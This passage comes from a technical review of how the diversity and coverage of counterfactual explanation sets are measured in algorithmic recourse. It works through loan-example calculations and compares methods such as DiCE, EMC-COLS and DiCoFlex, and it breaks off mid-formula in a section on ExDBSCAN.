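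Categories are harder to scale. Asael and colleagues compare a one-bedroom Manhattan condo with a five-bedroom house elsewhere in New York. The total distance is about 17, of which bedrooms, bathrooms and floor space contribute 15. The differences in home type and area contribute only 2, because each changed category counts as 1. A set that varied the type and area would score much lower than one that varied the number of rooms. Mothilal and colleagues avoid this by reporting separate diversity scores for continuous and categorical features. Readers then have two numbers to interpret, but one type of feature can't outweigh the other.

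Better category distances are possible. Asael and colleagues tried one in which moving from farming or fishing to a professional occupation has a distance of 4, and moving from widowed to never married has an infinite distance because it is impossible. This makes more sense between a person and a counterfactual than between two counterfactuals, because nobody has to move from one counterfactual to the other. An infinite distance would also make the average distance infinite. A measure of spread needs a distance that captures how different two options are, which may not be the same as the effort of changing.

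### What properties should a measure have?

Mironov and Prokhorenkova argue that a reliable measure of diversity for sets of a fixed size should have three properties:

- Monotonicity: if any distance between two members increases and the others stay the same, the score increases.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with something that isn't a duplicate increases the score.
- Continuity: tiny changes in the distances never make the score jump.

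They checked 14 existing measures and found none with all three properties. Average distance is monotonic and continuous but lacks uniqueness, as the example with 0.2 and 0.8 shows. Minimum distance, the determinant and the Vendi Score satisfy only continuity. Counting distinct members satisfies only uniqueness, and counting members more than t apart satisfies none.

Some of these failures matter less for counterfactuals than the tally suggests. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that the determinant isn't monotonic using three objects with pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 should lower the score but raises it from 0.278 to 0.312. With K = 1/(1 + distance), however, the original similarities correspond to distances of 4, 0.67 and 0.43. No ordinary distance could produce these values, because two objects can't be 4 apart if the path through the third is only 1.1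 long. Mironov and Prokhorenkova deliberately allow such cases to keep their theory general.

For three counterfactuals and an ordinary distance, the determinant never makes this mistake. Raising the similarity c between two members increases the determinant only if c is less than ab, the product of their similarities to the third member. If the distances to the third member are p and q, then

ab = 1/((1 + p)(1 + q)) = 1/(1 + p + q + pq)

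The two members are at most p + q apart, so c is at least 1/(1 + p + q), which is never less than ab.

The problem can occur with four counterfactuals, but it may be small. Suppose two features vary and the counterfactuals are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Moving the last one to (0.83, 0.83) brings it closer to the first and leaves its distances to the other two unchanged. The determinant should fall, but it rises from 0.346 to 0.347. The published counterexample for the Vendi Score depends on negative similarities, which 1/(1 + distance) never produces, so it doesn't show whether the score is monotonic for counterfactuals.

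Mironov and Prokhorenkova also construct two new measures with all three properties. One looks at every subset of two or more members and multiplies together all the distances within it. For each subset size, it keeps the largest product, and then it adds these up. In a variant that they suggest, each product becomes a geometric mean before the addition, so that all the terms are in the same units as the distances:

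score = Σₛ₌₂ᵏ [ largest geometric mean of the distances within any s members ]

Any subset that contains both copies of a duplicate has a product of zero, so it adds nothing to the score. The set with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.60, while the set with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 1.27. The computation becomes impractical for large collections, but a set of five counterfactuals has only 26 subsets to check, so computing power is no reason to avoid the measure here. It still seems not to be widely used in this field.

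It scores A at 0.07, B at 1.20 and C at 2.73, so even a measure with all three properties ranks C above B. Any monotonic measure must do the same, because every distance in C is larger than every distance in B. Monotonicity is sensible for choosing molecules to test, where the aim is to explore as much of the space as possible. But a larger gap between two options doesn't help someone who wants a loan if it comes only from making both options harder.

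*An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) reports a similar difficulty. It proposes four properties for diversity measures, but measures constructed to have all four could still give counter-intuitive results, so it adds a fifth. A list of properties can rule out bad measures without establishing that the remaining ones suit a particular purpose.

There are at least two ways to stop rewarding C for its size. The simplest is to divide the average distance by its limit, which is twice the average cost. A reaches 4% of its limit, while B and C both reach 100%, so B and C have equal spread and B has the lower cost. This keeps spread and cost separate, in line with the view of Mothilal and colleagues that the balance between diversity and proximity depends on the application.

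The other is to change what counts as similar. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function, which need not depend on distance. Suppose two counterfactuals have a similarity of 1 if they change the same features in the same directions, and 0 otherwise. The Vendi Score is then 1 for A, 3 for B, 3 for C and 1.89 for D. The score is now an effective number of actions, which is much closer to what an applicant cares about than the distance between points. This similarity function is crude, since it treats "raise income" and "raise income and cut debt" as completely different, and it would need a rule for ignoring trivial changes. But the resulting score ranks D between A and B, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the features.

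### Variety across people under the same name

Some papers use "diversity" for the variety of counterfactuals across different people. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, generate one counterfactual for each of N inputs and compute

diversity = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ d(xᵢ′, xⱼ′)

where xᵢ′ is the counterfactual for the i-th input. This looks like average pairwise distance, although as printed it is half the average, because the sum counts each pair once. The important difference is that the two counterfactuals in each pair belong to different people. The aim is to detect an explainer that sends everyone to nearly the same point, which is a real fault, but the score says nothing about whether any one person has a choice.

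The measured spread can also be high simply because the people in a dataset already differ from each other. An explainer that barely changes them will return varied results. Of the seven methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, the method of Wachter and colleagues made the smallest changes and had the highest "diversity" on both the Adult data and a dataset about law students. Fewer than 60% of its counterfactuals on those datasets were valid.

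## How can the coverage of a set be measured?

Most measures of spread rank set C above set B, although an applicant would be better off with B. Measures of coverage instead score a set by how much it covers. Depending on the measure, what it covers can be the features a person could change, the model's possible predictions, the trade-offs between criteria, the decision boundary near the person, or the needs of the people who might receive the set.

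### Other uses of the word

In *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, Smyth and Keane (2021) define "test coverage" as the share of inputs for which an explainer finds at least one good counterfactual, meaning one that is valid and changes no more than two features. This is a success rate, like the "coverage" of Mazzine and Martens. Recourse Bench labels its version more clearly, as "Validity (Success Rate)".

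Smyth and Keane's explainer searches the data for pairs of cases that received different decisions but differ in at most two features. It uses the pairs most similar to a new person as templates, changing the same features and taking the new values from real cases. With enough templates, test coverage rose above 80% on all ten datasets, and on average it nearly doubled compared with an earlier version that used one template. More people received a good counterfactual, but test coverage doesn't measure whether anyone had more than one to choose from.

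*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) uses "coverage" more strictly, to mean the share of people who receive at least one counterfactual they could carry out. In its experiment on census data, about 98% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the model's decision, but only 8% of the simulated people received one they could carry out.

### Counting the actions on offer

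The simplest measure of a set's coverage is the number of different actions in it. For each counterfactual, we record whether each feature goes up, goes down or stays the same, and then count the distinct patterns:

actions = number of distinct patterns ( sign(c₁ − x₁), …, sign(cₘ − xₘ) )

Here x is the original input, c is a counterfactual and m is the number of features. The count ranges from 1 to k. It is 1 for set A, 3 for sets B and C, and 2 for set D, which contains B1 twice and B2 once.

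The direction of a change matters because opposite changes to the same feature can suit different people. In the example from Mothilal and colleagues, the woman who works 45 hours a week received one counterfactual with 57 hours and another with 33. A count that ignored direction would treat the increase and the decrease as the same change.

Smyth and Keane use a related measure, feature diversity, which is the share of all features that at least one counterfactual changes:

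feature diversity = (number of features changed anywhere in the set) / m

Feature diversity is 0.33 for A, 1 for B and C, and 0.67 for D. In Smyth and Keane's experiments, it varied widely between datasets. Their counterfactuals changed over 80% of the features in a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, but only 25% in a credit dataset. On average, feature diversity was about three times as high as for the version with one template. Much of that gain came from the design of the methods, because one template can change at most two features, however many counterfactuals it produces.

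Ley and colleagues point to an older measure, developed for other kinds of explanation, that also counts distinct features but weights each by its importance to the model. For counterfactuals, including income would then raise the score more than including a feature that barely affects the decision.

Feature diversity needs a limit on how many features each counterfactual may change, such as Smyth and Keane's limit of two. Without a limit, a single counterfactual that improved income, debt and savings by 0.10 each would score a perfect 1. An evaluator who counts actions can set a tolerance so that a tiny extra change doesn't create a new pattern. The evaluation of DiCoFlex, for example, ignores changes of less than 5% of a continuous feature's range when it measures sparsity.

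A tolerance doesn't help with options that overlap. Suppose set E contains the following three counterfactuals, all of which just reach the threshold at a cost of 0.30:

- E1 raises income by 0.30.
- E2 raises income by 0.20 and cuts debt by 0.10.
- E3 raises income by 0.20 and raises savings by 0.10.

Set E contains three actions and has a feature diversity of 1, the same as set B. But all three actions require a higher income, so an applicant on a fixed salary cannot use any of them.

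### The range of each feature

Ley and colleagues define coverage by how far each feature moves in either direction:

coverage = (1/m) Σᵢ [ maxⱼ (cⱼ − x)ᵢ + maxⱼ (x − cⱼ)ᵢ ]

The sum is over features i, and each maximum is over counterfactuals j. The first term is the largest increase in a feature and the second is the largest decrease. But the original value appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels:

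(maxⱼ cⱼᵢ − xᵢ) + (xᵢ − minⱼ cⱼᵢ) = maxⱼ cⱼᵢ − minⱼ cⱼᵢ

As printed, the definition makes coverage the range of each feature across the set, averaged over the features. In set A, income ranges from 0.70 to 0.74 and the other features don't vary, so coverage is 0.04/3 = 0.013. In set B, every feature has a range of 0.30, so coverage is 0.30. In set C, the ranges are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80, so coverage is 0.67.

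This is really another measure of spread, and it ranks C above B for the same reason the others do. But it handles duplicates well, giving set D a score of 0.20, between those of A and B. It also separates set E (0.10) from set B, which counting actions did not.

Ley and colleagues may not have intended the original value to cancel. They write in the main text that the measure penalises a lack of change in either direction, which fits the printed formula. Under that formula, if every option raises income by at least 0.30, the "largest decrease" is −0.30 and lowers the score. But one of their figure captions describes taking the positive and negative changes separately and adding them up, which suggests that a missing decrease should count as zero. On that reading, A's coverage rises to 0.113, more than eight times its previous value, while B stays at 0.30 and C at 0.67. Anyone who reports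 this measure should therefore specify which version they used.

Their appendix gives the lowest score as 0, for a counterfactual identical to the original input. As printed, however, the formula gives 0 to any single counterfactual and to any number of copies of it. The line that derives the highest score has a minus sign where it needs a plus sign, but its result is correct. The maximum is the average distance between each feature's highest and lowest possible values, which is 1 in the loan example. If a feature has no upper limit, there is no maximum to divide by, so the score can't be normalised.

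Ley and colleagues also point out that two counterfactuals can be enough to reach the maximum, one with every feature at its highest value and one with every feature at its lowest. In their work on images of digits, these would be an all-white image and an all-black one. The loan model would refuse the second of these, since an applicant with no income, debt or savings scores 0. But three valid counterfactuals can reach the maximum:

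| Income | Debt | Savings | Model score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |

This set has perfect coverage, but no applicant would want it. Every option changes all three features and costs at least 1.40, compared with 0.30 for the members of B. The first option requires the applicant to take on as much debt as possible, and the third requires them to give up all income.

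One advantage of coverage over average distance and the determinant is that adding an option never lowers it. A fourth option that improves each feature by 0.10 lowers both of the other scores for set B, but leaves coverage at 0.30 because the new values lie within the existing ranges. Ley and colleagues generated 100 counterfactuals for one input and scored the first k of them for each k. As k grew, average distance and the determinant sometimes fell, but coverage never did.

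### The range of predictions

Three more measures from Ley and colleagues concern the model's predictions for the counterfactuals. They suit problems with many classes, such as recognising the ten digits. Here, n is the number of classes.

- Prediction coverage takes the highest probability that any counterfactual in the set receives for each class, and averages these over the n classes. It ranges from 1/n to 1, and a set needs at least n counterfactuals to reach 1.
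- Distinct labels is the share of the n classes that the model predicts for at least one counterfactual.
- Label entropy is −(1/ln n) Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of counterfactuals that the model puts in class j. It is 0 if they are all in one class and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the classes.

Suppose an ambiguous digit has ten counterfactuals, five of them clear 7s and five clear 9s. The distinct-labels score is 2/10 = 0.20 and the label entropy is 0.30. With nine 7s and one 9, the distinct-labels score is still 0.20, but the label entropy falls to 0.14. Both measures are informative here because Ley and colleagues want counterfactuals that the model classifies confidently, whichever digit it predicts.

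For a refused applicant, every valid counterfactual is an approval, so any valid set has a distinct-labels score of 1/2 and a label entropy of 0. Raising either score requires including a counterfactual that the model would classify as a refusal.

Prediction coverage can still vary, but not usefully. If p is the probability of approval, the highest probability of refusal in the set is 1 minus the lowest p, so

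prediction coverage = ½ + ½ (highest p − lowest p)

A set of three options scores 0.50 if each has a 99% chance of approval, whatever the options change. Replacing one with an option that has a 60% chance raises the score to 0.695. The applicant would gain nothing from this replacement, and the new option is less likely to be approved.

Ley and colleagues expected the label measures to be ineffective with only two classes. They suggested looking for different "modes" within a class, such as different ways of writing a 7. They counted these by hand and proposed that a clustering algorithm could do it instead. For loans, the modes would be different ways of being approved, so counting them would again mean counting actions.

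### The range of trade-offs

Hypervolume, from the benchmark by Dandl and colleagues, is also a measure of coverage, because it scores the range of trade-offs in a set. If f(c) is a counterfactual's scores on the chosen criteria and r is a reference point with the worst acceptable score on each, then

hypervolume = volume of the union, over all c in the set, of the boxes between f(c) and r

The criteria here are cost and the number of changed features, and the reference point is a cost of 1 and four changed features. B's members all have a cost of 0.30 and change one feature, so B's hypervolume is (1 − 0.30) × (4 − 1) = 2.1. The best members of C have a cost of 0.60, which gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.2. Unlike the measures of spread, hypervolume ranks B above C. But A again ties with B, and so do D and E.

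The result also depends on where the evaluator puts the reference point. If the worst acceptable cost is 10 instead of 1, B scores 29.1 and C scores 28.2, so B's lead shrinks from 75% to 3%.

Moving the reference point can reverse a ranking. Suppose we compare two single options, measuring closeness by straight-line distance. Raising income by 0.30 has a distance of 0.30 and changes one feature, while improving all three features by 0.10 has a distance of 0.17 and changes three. With the reference point at a distance of 0.40 and four changed features, the first option scores 0.30 and the second 0.23. If the reference distance is 0.32 instead, the first scores 0.06 and the second 0.15. If the reference point is at three changed features instead of four, the second option scores zero at any distance.

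Furman and colleagues report DiCoFlex's hypervolume scores as logarithms but do not specify the criteria or the reference point. DiCoFlex scored 2.0 on census data and 62.4 on credit-card default data. A difference this large probably comes from the number or scale of the quantities being multiplied, rather than from the choices people received. The scores may still be useful for comparing methods on the same dataset, if every method had the same reference point.

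Even within one dataset, a higher hypervolume doesn't always mean more options. When Furman and colleagues set DiCoFlex to avoid changing certain features of the census data, including native country, the hypervolume rose from 2.04 to 2.64. Ruling out changes can't give people more actions to choose from, but it can steer the samples towards better trade-offs, which hypervolume measures.

### Reproducing the decision boundary

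People may also want counterfactuals to understand the model, and a varied set might reveal more of its decision boundary. Mothilal and colleagues test this by using a nearest-neighbour rule as a simple stand-in for a person. The rule uses only the original input and its counterfactuals. It predicts approval for a new case that is closer to a counterfactual than to the original, and refusal otherwise.

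They then check how often the rule agrees with the model near the original input. They draw 1,000 random points from each of three spheres around that input, with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 MADs, and choose categorical feature values at random. They regard the rule as a best case of how a person might rationally extrapolate from the examples, and acknowledge that it can't replace experiments with people.

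In the loan example, the model approves anyone whose improvements in income, debt and savings add up to at least 0.30.

- Set A's rule approves people whose income is more than 0.15 higher than the applicant's.
- Set B's rule approves people who are better off by more than 0.15 on any one feature.
- Set C's rule approves people whose income is more than 0.30 higher, whose debt is more than 0.30 lower, or whose savings are more than 0.40 higher.

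Someone who had learned only from A would think that debt and savings made no difference, but B and C show that all three features matter. The test captures this added information, which a single counterfactual can miss.

Its scores can be misleading, though. Assume again that each feature has a MAD of 0.10. Within 1 MAD of the applicant, the model and all three rules refuse everyone, so every set gets a perfect score. Within 2 MADs, the model approves about 1% of points, while B's rule approves 13%, A's approves 4% and C's approves none. The accuracies are then 87% for B, 95% for A and 99% for C, so B, the most useful set, gets the lowest score.

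B does badly partly because its counterfactuals are close to the original. A nearest-neighbour rule draws its boundary halfway between the original and a counterfactual. If the counterfactual lies on the model's boundary, as the closest ones do, the rule approves some people the model rejects. C's members lie about twice as far from the original, which puts the halfway point near the model's boundary for people who change only one feature.

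Mothilal and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of the rule's approvals that are correct with the share of the model's approvals that the rule reproduces. This removes C's advantage, since a rule that approves nobody scores 0. But A and B score only about 0.05 each, so F1 hardly separates them. The test needs a neighbourhood in which both decisions are reasonably common, and the right size will differ between applicants.

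### Cost over possible people

None of the measures so far takes account of who might receive the set. Yadav and colleagues do so by imagining many people in the applicant's position, each of whom finds different changes easy or hard. A person needs only one good option, so each set is judged by the cheapest option for each person:

EMC = (1/M) Σᵢ min over c in the set of Cost(x, c; Cᵢ)

EMC stands for expected minimum cost, and lower values are better. Each Cᵢ is a cost function that specifies how hard each possible change is for one imagined person, and M is the number of imagined people.

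In the loan example, suppose the applicant is equally likely to be any of three people. The first finds income easy to change, the second debt, and the third savings. Each finds the other two features five times as hard to change.

Set A's lowest-cost option for all three people is to raise income by 0.30. This costs the first person 0.30 and the other two 5 × 0.30 = 1.50 each, an average of 1.10. Set B has an easy option for everyone, at a cost of 0.30. Set C also has an easy option for everyone, but the costs are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80, an average of 0.67. B now beats C because making options more extreme raises their cost without any benefit.

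We can also count the people who have an option with a cost of at most 0.50. This is one third of them for A, all for B and none for C. The following table compares these two scores with the earlier measures, using the printed formula for feature coverage and the first reference point for hypervolume.

| Measure | Better if | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct actions | higher | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
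| Feature diversity | higher | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Feature coverage | higher | 0.013 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hypervolume (cost and sparsity) | higher | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Mean cheapest cost | lower | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| People with an option at 0.50 or less | higher | 1/3 | all | none | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Only the last two measures put B alone in first place. They also detect the problem with set E, whose options all require a higher income. Duplicates only waste a place in the set, and adding an option never worsens the score. But EMC doesn't reward variety for its own sake. If one counterfactual were the easiest for everyone to achieve, a set containing only that one would get the best possible score. That is reasonable if variety is meant to meet unknown needs, but less so if it is meant to help people understand the model.

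### EMC-COLS and its results

Yadav and colleagues also built an explainer, EMC-COLS, that searches for the set with the lowest EMC. It needs a supply of imagined people, which it generates in four steps:

1. Pick at random which features the person is willing to change.
2. Divide a preference score of 1 at random among those features.
3. Set the cost of each change by mixing two ideas of effort in random proportions. One is the number of steps involved, so going from high school to a master's degree takes two. The other is how far the change moves the person within the population's ranking on that feature.
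4. Lower the cost of changes to preferred features and add a little random noise.

Each change to a feature has a cost between 0 and 1, or infinity if the change is impossible, and the cost of a counterfactual is the sum of the costs of its changes.

The search, COLS, starts with a set and repeatedly creates new candidates by altering two features of each member. It swaps in any candidate that lowers the EMC, so the score never gets worse. These swaps are quick to evaluate because replacing one member doesn't change the other members' costs for each person. With a pairwise diversity score, each replacement would change the distances to all the other members. A variant, P-COLS, runs several searches from different starting sets and keeps the best result.

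Yadav and colleagues evaluated explainers on new simulated people whose costs were hidden during the search. Each explainer produced ten counterfactuals per person and could query the model up to 5,000 times. They called a person satisfied if their cheapest counterfactual cost less than 1, and covered if any of their counterfactuals had a finite cost. They also reported the average cost of each person's cheapest counterfactual. The comparison included DiCE, AR and a random search.

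| Method | Census: satisfied | Covered | Average pairwise distance | Reoffending: satisfied | Covered | Average pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.11 |
| AR | 49.9% | 56.9% | 0.18 | 65.8% | 66.6% | 0.12 |
| Random search | 6.3% | 31.8% | 0.48 | 30.0% | 39.2% | 0.42 |
| COLS | 72.6% | 76.1% | 0.26 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.29 |
| P-COLS | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.26 | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.29 |

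The share of people P-COLS satisfied was 25.9 percentage points higher than for AR, the next best method, on the census data and 17.9 points higher on the reoffending data. (The paper's text attributes the 25.9-point difference to the reoffending data, but its results table doesn't.) Most of the benefit remained with three counterfactuals per person, and using 20 imagined people worked nearly as well as using 1,000. Yadav and colleagues later published the approach under the name *INSPIRE* (2024).

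They conclude that diversity may not be necessary for satisfying people, since random search produced the most varied sets but satisfied few people. In a further test, they used the same basic search to optimise different objectives on the census data. Optimising EMC satisfied 49.8% of people, while optimising diversity satisfied 0.0%.

This is good evidence against maximising spread on its own. The search for diversity didn't limit the size of the changes, and its counterfactuals altered nearly two thirds of the features on average. But the table doesn't suggest that variety is useless. COLS and P-COLS produced more spread-out sets than every other method except random search, even though neither optimises for spread. Looking for options that suit different people seems to produce moderate variety as a by-product.

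DiCE's very low scores should also be read with caution. On the census data, its counterfactuals changed about half of the features, so most of them probably included a change the simulated person could not make. The query limit may have lowered its scores too. If each of the ten candidates uses one query per step, 5,000 queries allow only 500 steps, the minimum in DiCE's default settings.

### Are the costs just guesses?

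Yadav and colleagues invented both the people EMC-COLS is designed for and the people used to evaluate it. In the main experiment, the same random procedure generated both groups, which gives EMC-COLS an advantage over methods designed without that procedure.

Yadav and colleagues tested this by preparing sets of explanations for simulated people who think only in steps and evaluating them on people who think only in population rankings, and the reverse. The share of satisfied people barely changed. When they altered which features people were willing to change, performance dropped a little and then levelled off. These tests make it less likely that the results depend on one detail of the procedure. But all the simulated people had preferences of the same general form, and real people's preferences might not fit that form.

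They also asked three research assistants to act as 100 simulated people and choose between the options from COLS and AR. The assistants preferred COLS in 57% of cases and AR in 25%, with no preference in the rest. The assistants had been told which preferences to follow, so this suggests that COLS serves those preferences well, but it doesn't show that real applicants have them.

Even without a cost function, adding up the absolute changes, as in the loan example, still assumes that everyone finds every feature equally hard to change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that researchers had assumed, without empirical evidence, that people accept the recourse with the smallest gap between their current and desired states.

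An evaluator can also check how much a conclusion depends on the guess. In the loan example, B has the lowest mean cost whether the other two features are slightly or much harder to change. The order of A and C does depend on the guess, because C ranks ahead if the difficult features are five times as hard to change, but A ranks ahead if they are less than about 2.8 times as hard. An evaluator could therefore trust the first result, but would need better information about how hard the features are for people to change before trusting the second.

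One way to get that information is to ask people to compare changes. Choudhury and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each feature i a strength βᵢ and predicts that people will choose to change feature i over feature j with probability

P(i over j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The cost of changing a feature is then −β, rescaled so that the costs add up to 1. If people choose to change income over debt 75% of the time, the two strengths differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. But the comparisons determine only this difference. Strengths of −1 and −2.1 make debt about twice as costly as income, while strengths of −10 and −11.1 make it only 11% more costly, and both pairs predict the same choices. The comparisons alone therefore can't establish that one change is five times as hard as another, and EMC depends on ratios of this kind.

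People may also find it unnatural to compare isolated features. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) proposes asking them which of two complete recourses would be easier and inferring the cost of each feature from their answers. This worked in simulation, but there is no proof yet that it always works.

Before generating any recourse, researchers at Saarland University (2026) ask each person to specify which features they can change and to rank or score their preferences. EMC-COLS can also use such answers instead of its random ones.

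In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) test the popular cost functions. They argue that nobody had seriously benchmarked these functions before, and propose four metrics for whether a function meets the minimum requirements of a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only after Kenny and colleagues added many more comparisons, labelled by large language models in place of people.

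These results partly answer the objection, because they show that some cost functions are better than others and that researchers can test which. They don't establish what a particular applicant would find hard, and the best functions relied on a language model's judgement of human effort. For now, an EMC score is most convincing when the same set ranks first under several plausible cost functions, as B does in the loan example.

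## What have comparisons of set-producing methods found?

Most comparisons of set-producing methods include DiCE, first as the new method and later as the established one. It outperformed the other methods in some comparisons and ranked near the bottom in others. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things and used different rules for which counterfactuals to keep.

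### DiCE against simpler searches

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE in 2020 on four datasets, covering census incomes, reoffending, German credit applicants and loans from the company LendingClub. They trained a small neural network on each and requested between one and ten counterfactuals for each of 500 randomly chosen inputs. To measure what the diversity term adds, they compared DiCE with two baselines. One repeats a search for a single counterfactual from k random starting points, where k is the number of counterfactuals requested, and the other is DiCE with the diversity weight set to zero.

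DiCE's validity stayed near 100% for every k, while the baselines' validity fell as k rose. Part of that fall comes from repetition, since duplicates count only once. The reoffending dataset, which has only five features, was the hardest. When ten counterfactuals were requested on this dataset, random restarts produced mostly duplicates or invalid results, and neither baseline found more than six for any person.

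On the LendingClub data, random restarts were also almost always valid, so the methods differed in how spread out their counterfactuals were. The average pairwise distance between DiCE's counterfactuals on continuous features grew with k, and at k = 10 it was up to eleven times the baselines'. On all four datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original input.

In one of their LendingClub examples, the four counterfactuals are spread out, but all depend on the same change, which the applicant can't make directly. The applicant has an income of about $70,000 and a loan grade of D. The counterfactuals have incomes from about $61,000 to $131,000, and some also change the state of residence, home ownership or the purpose of the loan. But all four raise the loan grade to A or B, and LendingClub assigns that grade.

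Diverse sets can also include impossible changes. On the census data, nearly 80% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the person's education, and over a third of those were infeasible. Most of the infeasible ones gave the person a higher degree without making them older. These counterfactuals count toward the diversity scores like any others.

Mothilal and colleagues also compared DiCE with Russell's method, using linear models. They averaged only over people for whom Russell's method returned the requested number of counterfactuals, which kept the set sizes equal. DiCE's sets were more diverse on every dataset, and on the census and LendingClub data they were also closer to the original and sparser. Although Russell's solver is exact, the method's prohibitions probably raised its average distance by pushing later counterfactuals further out.

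They also compared their nearest-neighbour rule with LIME, a popular explanation method that fits a simple linear model around one input. On the census data, with four counterfactuals and test points within 0.5 MAD, the rule reached an F1 of 0.44, against 0.19 for LIME. LIME used 5,000 sampled points and the rule only five. On the LendingClub data, at k = 10 and within the same radius, the rule did worse than LIME because it missed many approvals.

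This is evidence for counterfactuals but provides little evidence for diversity, because sets from both baselines did about as well as DiCE's on every dataset except LendingClub. The scores also improved so quickly as k increased that Mothilal and colleagues thought two counterfactuals might be enough for the rule.

### A comparison of diverse explainers without a diversity score

Yuan and colleagues compared four explainers in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. Three come from the DiCE library but don't use the original DiCE paper's gradient search. DiCE-Random samples changes at random, DiCE-Genetic searches for them with a genetic algorithm, and DiCE-KDTree looks up existing people in the training data. The fourth, Alibi-CFRL, trains a generator by reinforcement learning. They compared the explainers at the level of individual people, the features that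 matter most to their predictions, and whole datasets.

The model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and each explainer returned five counterfactuals per person. An input counted as a success if at least one of the five was valid. The constraints prevented some features from changing, prevented others from decreasing and, in the census data, required a higher age if education increased.

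| Explainer | Census: inputs with a valid counterfactual | Meeting all constraints | Seconds per set | German credit: inputs with a valid counterfactual | Meeting all constraints | Seconds per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi-CFRL | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 100% | 91.3% | 0.07 |
| DiCE-Random | 76.0% | 1.0% | 0.16 | 100% | 76.1% | 0.22 |
| DiCE-Genetic | 76.0% | 0% | 0.68 | 100% | 0% | 2.61 |
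| DiCE-KDTree | 76.0% | 0% | 0.41 | 100% | 0% | 1.88 |

A set needs only one valid counterfactual to pass the validity rule. An explainer that gave everybody one valid counterfactual and four useless ones would therefore score 100%, although nobody would have a choice of valid counterfactuals.

Yuan and colleagues describe diversity as desirable but don't score it, so their tables can't show which explainer offers the most varied options, though their examples give some idea. In one, a 41-year-old man has a capital gain of 2,174. All five of Alibi-CFRL's counterfactuals raise this to between 9,349 and 9,539. Four of DiCE-Random's five raise it to between 19,004 and 75,157, a range about 300 times as wide. DiCE-Random would score much higher on a measure of spread, but the main change in both sets is a much larger capital gain. DiCE-Random's set also varies in less helpful ways. In one option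 the man drops out of school, and in another he is recorded as a wife.

The results for DiCE-KDTree need particular caution. It selects its counterfactuals from the training data, so their distance to the nearest training example should be zero. The reported distances are instead exactly 8 on the census data and 13 on the German data, the number of categorical features in each dataset. This suggests that the calculation counted every categorical feature as a mismatch, perhaps because of an encoding error. The conclusion that invented counterfactuals outperform real examples is partly based on these scores.

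### DiCoFlex and the size of its lead

Furman and colleagues tested DiCoFlex, which samples from a trained generative model, on five datasets. Its rivals were DiCE and C-CHVAE, which searches a compressed version of the data learned by another generative model. Each method generated up to 100 counterfactuals per person, and the researchers picked ten valid ones at random. They also tested a sparse version of DiCoFlex that prefers to change fewer continuous features. They measured diversity by hypervolume, on a logarithmic scale:

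| Dataset | DiCoFlex | Sparse DiCoFlex | C-CHVAE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2.04 | 0.38 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| Bank marketing | 3.81 | 3.01 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Credit-card default | 62.43 | 61.59 | 53.71 | 51.18 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.67 | 15.81 | 9.76 | 9.18 |

On the fifth dataset, from LendingClub, DiCoFlex scored 13.12 and C-CHVAE 7.45. One version of DiCoFlex therefore led on every dataset, but the sparse version came last on the census data.

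The size of these leads is as hard to interpret as the scores. If the logarithms are natural, DiCoFlex's hypervolume is about four times DiCE's on the census data and about 76,000 times DiCE's on the default data.

Better average scores on the separate criteria don't guarantee a higher hypervolume either. On the census data, the sparse version's counterfactuals were closer to the original on continuous features than the standard version's (0.37 against 0.58), changed fewer of those features and were more plausible, though they changed slightly more categorical features. Yet the sparse version's hypervolume was much lower. It may have offered a narrower range of trade-offs, but checking this would require a direct measure of spread or of distinct actions.

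The methods differ more clearly in how far their counterfactuals are from the original. DiCE's were about nine times as far away as DiCoFlex's on the census data, ten times on the marketing data, five times on Give Me Some Credit and twice on the default data.

All the set-producing methods show 100% validity because the researchers discarded invalid counterfactuals before scoring. Explainers that return a single counterfactual had no pool to choose from, and one of them, ReViSE, had a validity of 17% on the default data. These figures therefore don't show that set-producing methods are more reliable per attempt. The researchers also chose the ten counterfactuals at random, so the diversity scores reflect a typical sample, whereas a lender with 100 candidates could select the ten that differ most.

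### ExDBSCAN and scores above the ceiling

Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026), in *ExDBSCAN*, apply counterfactuals to clustering instead of classification. DBSCAN is an algorithm that groups data points lying in the same dense region and labels isolated points as noise. A counterfactual shows how a point would have to change to join a chosen cluster. ExDBSCAN selects points v₁, …, vₖ inside that cluster by looking for a low value of

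energy = Σᵢ<ⱼ 1/D(vᵢ, vⱼ) + Σᵢ d(x, vᵢ)²

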